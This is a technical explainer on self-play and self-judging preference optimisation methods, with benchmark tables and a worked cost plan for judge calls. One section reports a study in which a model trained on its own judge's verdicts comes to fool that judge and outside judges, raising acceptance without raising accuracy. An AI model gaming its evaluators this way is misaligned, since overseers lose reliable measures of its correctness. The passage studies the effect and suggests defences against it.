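A small preference model takes much less compute to run than a large judge. Wu and colleagues' self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) samples five responses per prompt and uses PairRM, a model with 0.4 billion parameters, to estimate how often each would win. It then trains the new policy so that the log-ratio of its probability for a response to the old policy's moves towards a value proportional to how far the estimated win rate is above or below one half.

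Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, found a flaw in these estimates. Two responses that mean the same thing should each win about half the time, but PairRM often gave one of them a win probability close to one, even when their measured similarity was above 0.9. The policy then trains hard on a difference that may be noise. Their repair shrinks the estimated win rate $P$ towards one half as the similarity $S$ of the two responses rises:

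$$P_c = \tfrac12 + (1-S)\left(P-\tfrac12\right).$$

For a win rate of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.95, the corrected value is 0.52. S-SPPO also adds a term that pushes apart the policy's internal representations of the two responses. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B:

| Test and method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate, SPPO | 31.73 | 35.15 | 38.77 |
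| Length-controlled win rate, S-SPPO | 31.33 | 37.07 | 40.95 |
| MT-Bench, SPPO | 8.01 | 7.97 | 7.93 |
| MT-Bench, S-SPPO | 8.03 | 8.21 | 8.22 |
| Arena-Hard, SPPO | 31.0 | 30.1 | 29.8 |
| Arena-Hard, S-SPPO | 30.0 | 30.6 | 31.5 |

The evidence for overconfidence is stronger than the evidence that it ruins training. SPPO's drop on Arena-Hard, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues call a severe collapse, is 1.2 points on a 500-prompt test with a standard error of about two points. The drop on MT-Bench is also within the noise, and SPPO's win rate on AlpacaEval rose every round. Still, with a different version of GPT-4 as the judge, the correction for similarity alone raised the final win rate from 44.79 to 46.16, and the full method reached 47.46.

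The correction also has a weakness, because similar texts can differ in quality. Two solutions to an arithmetic problem may differ only in the final digit, and the correction would discard most of a correct verdict that only one is right.

### The model judges itself

A developer can avoid calls to an outside judge by having the model judge its own responses. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. The model wrote four responses to each prompt and scored each one three times on a scale from zero to five. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores formed a DPO pair, unless the scores were tied. After training on these pairs, the model wrote and scored the responses for the next round.

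The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then to 20.44%. These figures are not corrected for length, and the average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters over the same rounds. The model did not improve on mathematics or logical reasoning. A later method, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), tries to fix this by having the model judge each step of a solution.

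The model's judging ability came partly from people. Yuan and colleagues discarded example evaluations whose scores disagreed with human rankings and trained the first model on the remaining 1,630. The model then extrapolated from those rankings to new prompts.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*, added judging to SFT. Their method, SELF-JUDGE, turns each human preference pair into two training examples. In one, the model learns to write the preferred response, and in the other, it sees both responses and learns to output a single token naming the better one. A frozen copy of the resulting model then labels pairs of new responses while the policy trains on them.

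Llama 2 7B won 44.9% of comparisons on the original AlpacaEval after SELF-JUDGE, 35.1% after DPO on the same human preferences, and 33.5% after RLHF with a separate reward model. The judge agreed with people on only about 68% of held-out pairs, compared with 66% for the reward model. Imperfect labels on the model's current responses were therefore more useful here than human labels on old ones. MT-Bench scores were almost the same, at 4.80 for SELF-JUDGE and 4.73 for DPO.

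### Labels from the implicit reward

A model that has been through DPO already contains a scoring function, the implicit reward. DICE, the method in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), uses it to label new responses. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. The implicit reward scores them, with the policy from before the last round of DPO as the reference, and a penalty for length lowers the scores of longer responses.
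3. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring one the rejected one.
4. The policy trains with DPO on a mixture of these pairs and older ones from the original preference dataset.

The strength of the length penalty is set so that preferred and rejected responses are about equally long on average. The table gives length-controlled win rates:

| Method | Zephyr 7B: start / round 1 / round 2 | Llama 3 8B: start / round 1 / round 2 |
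|---|---|---|
| More DPO on the original pairs | 12.69 / 13.40 / 4.96 | 18.20 / 20.22 / 21.04 |
| Model prompted to judge itself | 12.69 / 15.36 / 14.14 | 18.20 / 20.30 / 21.80 |
| DICE | 12.69 / 19.03 / 20.71 | 18.20 / 25.08 / 27.55 |

At this size, the implicit reward was a better self-judge than a separate reward model trained on the same preferences, agreeing with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs compared with 62.4%. Without the length penalty or the older pairs, Zephyr reached only 13.32% in the first round. Adding the length penalty alone raised this to 18.88%. The method brought no sustained improvement beyond three rounds, and training can collapse if the original DPO model is poor.

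SPIN also produces an implicit reward, but that reward is trained to favour the targets, so using it to label pairs would restore the fixed ranking of targets above the model's own responses. The first DPO run needs real preference labels.

In *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked how few labels are enough. They ran DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs, 3.3% of the UltraFeedback dataset, and then had the model write two responses to each of 58,000 new prompts over three rounds. They used the implicit reward to pick the better response, and softened the labels with the lowest model confidence to limit the effect of wrong ones.

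An SFT version of Mistral 7B had a length-controlled win rate of 7.58%, which rose to 9.03% after DPO on the 2,000 pairs and to 15.39% after the three rounds. Zephyr, trained with DPO on the full set of labels, scored 11.75%. Replacing the implicit reward with PairRM labels gave 11.87%, and prompted self-judging gave 9.28%. The win rate after two rounds increased with the number of seed labels, from 10.4% with about 500 to 16.2% with 2,000 and 18.5% with 6,000.

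The gains were much smaller on better models. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-controlled win rate rose only from 24.17% to 25.03% after the initial DPO, but the uncorrected rate rose by more than nine points, which suggests that the model had mainly learned to write longer responses. The choice of reference policy also matters. In one round with Mistral, measuring the implicit reward against the original SFT model gave 15.08%, while measuring it against the previous round's model, as DICE does, gave 13.73%.

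GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, as Lee and colleagues point out, although Kim and colleagues describe the seed labels they took from it as human. In these experiments, therefore, both DICE and Spread Preference Annotation extended GPT-4's preferences to new responses.

### When the judge's errors feed back

Only some of these methods bring an external annotator back into training. The others take preferences from an earlier source and store them in the model:

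| Method | Labeller during training | Earlier source of its preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Online AI feedback | a larger language model | that model's own training |
| SPPO and S-SPPO | PairRM | existing preference data |
| Self-rewarding | the current policy | human rankings |
| SELF-JUDGE | a frozen copy of the starting policy | human comparisons |
| DICE | the current policy's implicit reward | GPT-4's ratings |
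| Spread Preference Annotation | the current policy's implicit reward | 2,000 of GPT-4's ratings |

In the last four rows, the labeller and the policy share the same weights or origin. If they also share an error that favours a flawed answer, the policy is likely to write that answer and the labeller is likely to mark it as preferred. Training then makes the answer more common. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, concludes that repeated self-evaluation needs evidence that depends on neither the policy nor the judge.

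Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this effect on school mathematics. Qwen3-4B answered the GSM8K problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained with DPO to prefer those it had accepted. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

If $a$ is the share of correct answers, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects, the gap between the acceptance rate and the true accuracy is

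$$(1-a)f - am.$$

The gap can't exceed $1-a$, so a model that is usually right has few chances to deceive its judge. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by having the model answer without written reasoning. With reasoning, models started at 76 to 88% accuracy and the gap was only 9 to 13 points.

Freezing the judge, as SELF-JUDGE does, would not have prevented the problem. The original Qwen3-4B accepted 65% of the starting policy's wrong answers and 89% of the trained policy's. Outside judges also accepted many wrong answers. Qwen3-14B accepted 57% before training and 77% after, and a panel of three models from different families unanimously accepted 55% after training. An outside annotator is therefore less exposed to the policy's errors but can still accept them.

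A judge told to recompute the solution still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but one that had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's accepted about 1%. Committing first requires a question with one short answer that the judge can compare with its own, so it doesn't help with essays.

### Answers that a program can check

Zhou also ran a version that labelled the training data by exact comparison with the known solutions. Accuracy rose by three percentage points, and the judge's acceptance rate hardly changed. A checker can also supply preference pairs for DPO by testing several sampled responses and pairing one that passes with one that fails. These labels add information about correctness that neither persuasive wording from the policy nor a language-model judge's opinion can change.

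A prompt gives a pair only if the responses include both a success and a failure. If each response is right with probability $p$, five independent samples contain both with probability

$$1 - p^5 - (1-p)^5.$$

If a model samples five responses to a problem and each independently passes a correctness check with probability $p$, the chance of getting at least one pass and one failure is 94% when $p$ is 0.5, 41% when $p$ is 0.1 or 0.9, and 5% when $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99. With such a check, the model therefore learns most from problems of medium difficulty. If all five responses fail, a target that passes the check can still be the preferred response.

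Checkers make mistakes when their tests don't cover the whole task. A string comparison rejects correct answers written in a different form, and a weak set of tests accepts programs with errors. If the answer key is taken from the final answers in the target responses, the checker also repeats any mistakes in those answers. A developer should try the checker on deliberately wrong answers and unusual correct ones before training.

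### Rejecting only the part that differs

A developer can also keep the targets but stop SPIN from penalising a whole response that is partly right. *DRIFT* (Liao, Song and Lu, AAAI 2026) does this by removing from the loss the longest sequence of tokens that the target and the model's response share in the same order. If the target summary is "The meeting moved to Friday at noon" and the model writes "The meeting moved to Thursday at noon", the SPIN loss applies only to "Friday" and "Thursday". A second loss raises the probability of each target word at the position where it is already most likely.

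They trained Qwen2.5-3B on summaries and measured word overlap with the targets using ROUGE-1:

| Method | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 44.00 | 46.03 | 46.14 | 46.11 | 44.86 |
| DRIFT | 44.00 | 47.29 | 48.35 | 48.60 | 48.74 |

DRIFT's first-round score fell to 46.49 without the masking and to 46.99 without the second loss, so both parts contributed. The method also avoided SPIN's later decline.

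The repair doesn't solve the problem that the audit found. The loss still favours the target wherever the two texts differ, and ROUGE doesn't reward a better summary for words that the target lacks. Masking also depends on wording, so the loss would reject most of "They will now meet on Friday at midday", which is as correct as the target but shares few words with it in the same order. DRIFT suits tasks where good answers closely resemble the target. Xie's method accounts for meaning instead by reducing the weight of equivalent formulas, but it needs a program that can recognise equivalence.

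### A worked choice

For example, a developer might have a 7B model that has been through SFT and 20,000 prompts, each with a target from a GPT-4-class model. If a program can check the answers to 4,700 of the prompts and the developer sets aside another 300 for the audit, 15,000 open-ended prompts remain for training.

The checkable prompts should never use the fixed ranking. The model writes five responses to each prompt, 23,500 in all, and the program labels them without calling a judge.

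For the open-ended prompts, the developer repeats the audit before each round, which takes 600 judge calls, and corrects the result for the judge's errors. The procedure then depends on the model's share of wins:

| Model's share of wins | Responses per prompt | Source of the preferred response | Judge calls per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 1 | always the target | 0 |
| 20 to 45% | 5 | the winner between the target and the model's best response | 30,000 |
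| Above 45% | 5 | the winner between the model's best and worst responses | 30,000 |

The lower threshold assumes a judge that is right 80% of the time. A true share of 20% then appears as 32% in the raw audit, so switching at a raw 20% would be far too early. With a less accurate judge, the lower threshold would need to be higher. The upper threshold is the audit's cautious cut-off. No study has tested this schedule.

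In the middle row, a small reward model on the developer's own machines picks the best and worst of the five responses. The outside judge then compares the best one with the target in both orders, which takes two calls per prompt. The winner becomes the preferred response, and the model's worst response becomes the rejected one. If the verdict changes with the order, the developer uses the model's own best response as the preferred one, because it is closer to what the model can already write. Keeping the targets in this comparison is worthwhile, because removing GPT-4o's answers from the candidates lowered the score of Tsai and colleagues' model by about seven points.

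In the last row, the judge compares the model's best and worst responses directly, without the target. A pair counts only if the same response wins in both orders. In both judged stages, the developer should also discard pairs of nearly identical responses, since S-SPPO's results suggest that verdicts on those are mostly noise.

Suppose the corrected shares before three rounds are 10%, 25% and 40%. The first round uses the fixed ranking and the next two use the judge. With a final audit, the total is 62,400 calls, compared with 92,400 if the judge labelled every round. Each judged round needs 98,500 responses, including those to the checkable prompts. Generating them would take about three hours at the speed of the original SPIN run on eight A100 GPUs. Rating all six texts in one call, as DNO does, would halve the calls, but each call would be longer and the order of the texts could affect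 the ratings.

Five responses per prompt should be enough. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model to choose the best and worst of five. On hard prompts, choosing the preferred response from 20 samples didn't improve the result, and taking it from Llama 3 70B left the length-controlled win rate unchanged in one setting and lowered it from 34.4% to 26.1% in another. This is a reason not to impose the targets on the prompts that are hardest for the model.

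The developer may save judge calls by skipping those prompts. Xiao, Kim and colleagues ranked prompts by the average reward of ten responses and trained only on the easiest 30%. This raised the win rate from 34.4% with all the prompts to 38.9% for Tulu 3 8B, and from 29.2% to 31.4% for Mistral 7B. They compared different cut-offs on the same benchmark, which probably inflates the gain, and the stronger Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did about equally well on hard and easy prompts. Dropping only the hardest quarter is more cautious and would reduce the judge calls from 30,000 to 22,500 per round, but the developer would have to generate ten responses per prompt to get a stable ranking.

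If 30,000 calls per round are too expensive, the developer can collect about 2,000 human comparisons of the model's own responses, run DPO on them, and use the implicit reward, with a length penalty, to label the rest. Two rounds are a sensible limit, given the results for DICE. People or an outside model should still do the audit, because the implicit reward can't detect errors it shares with the policy.
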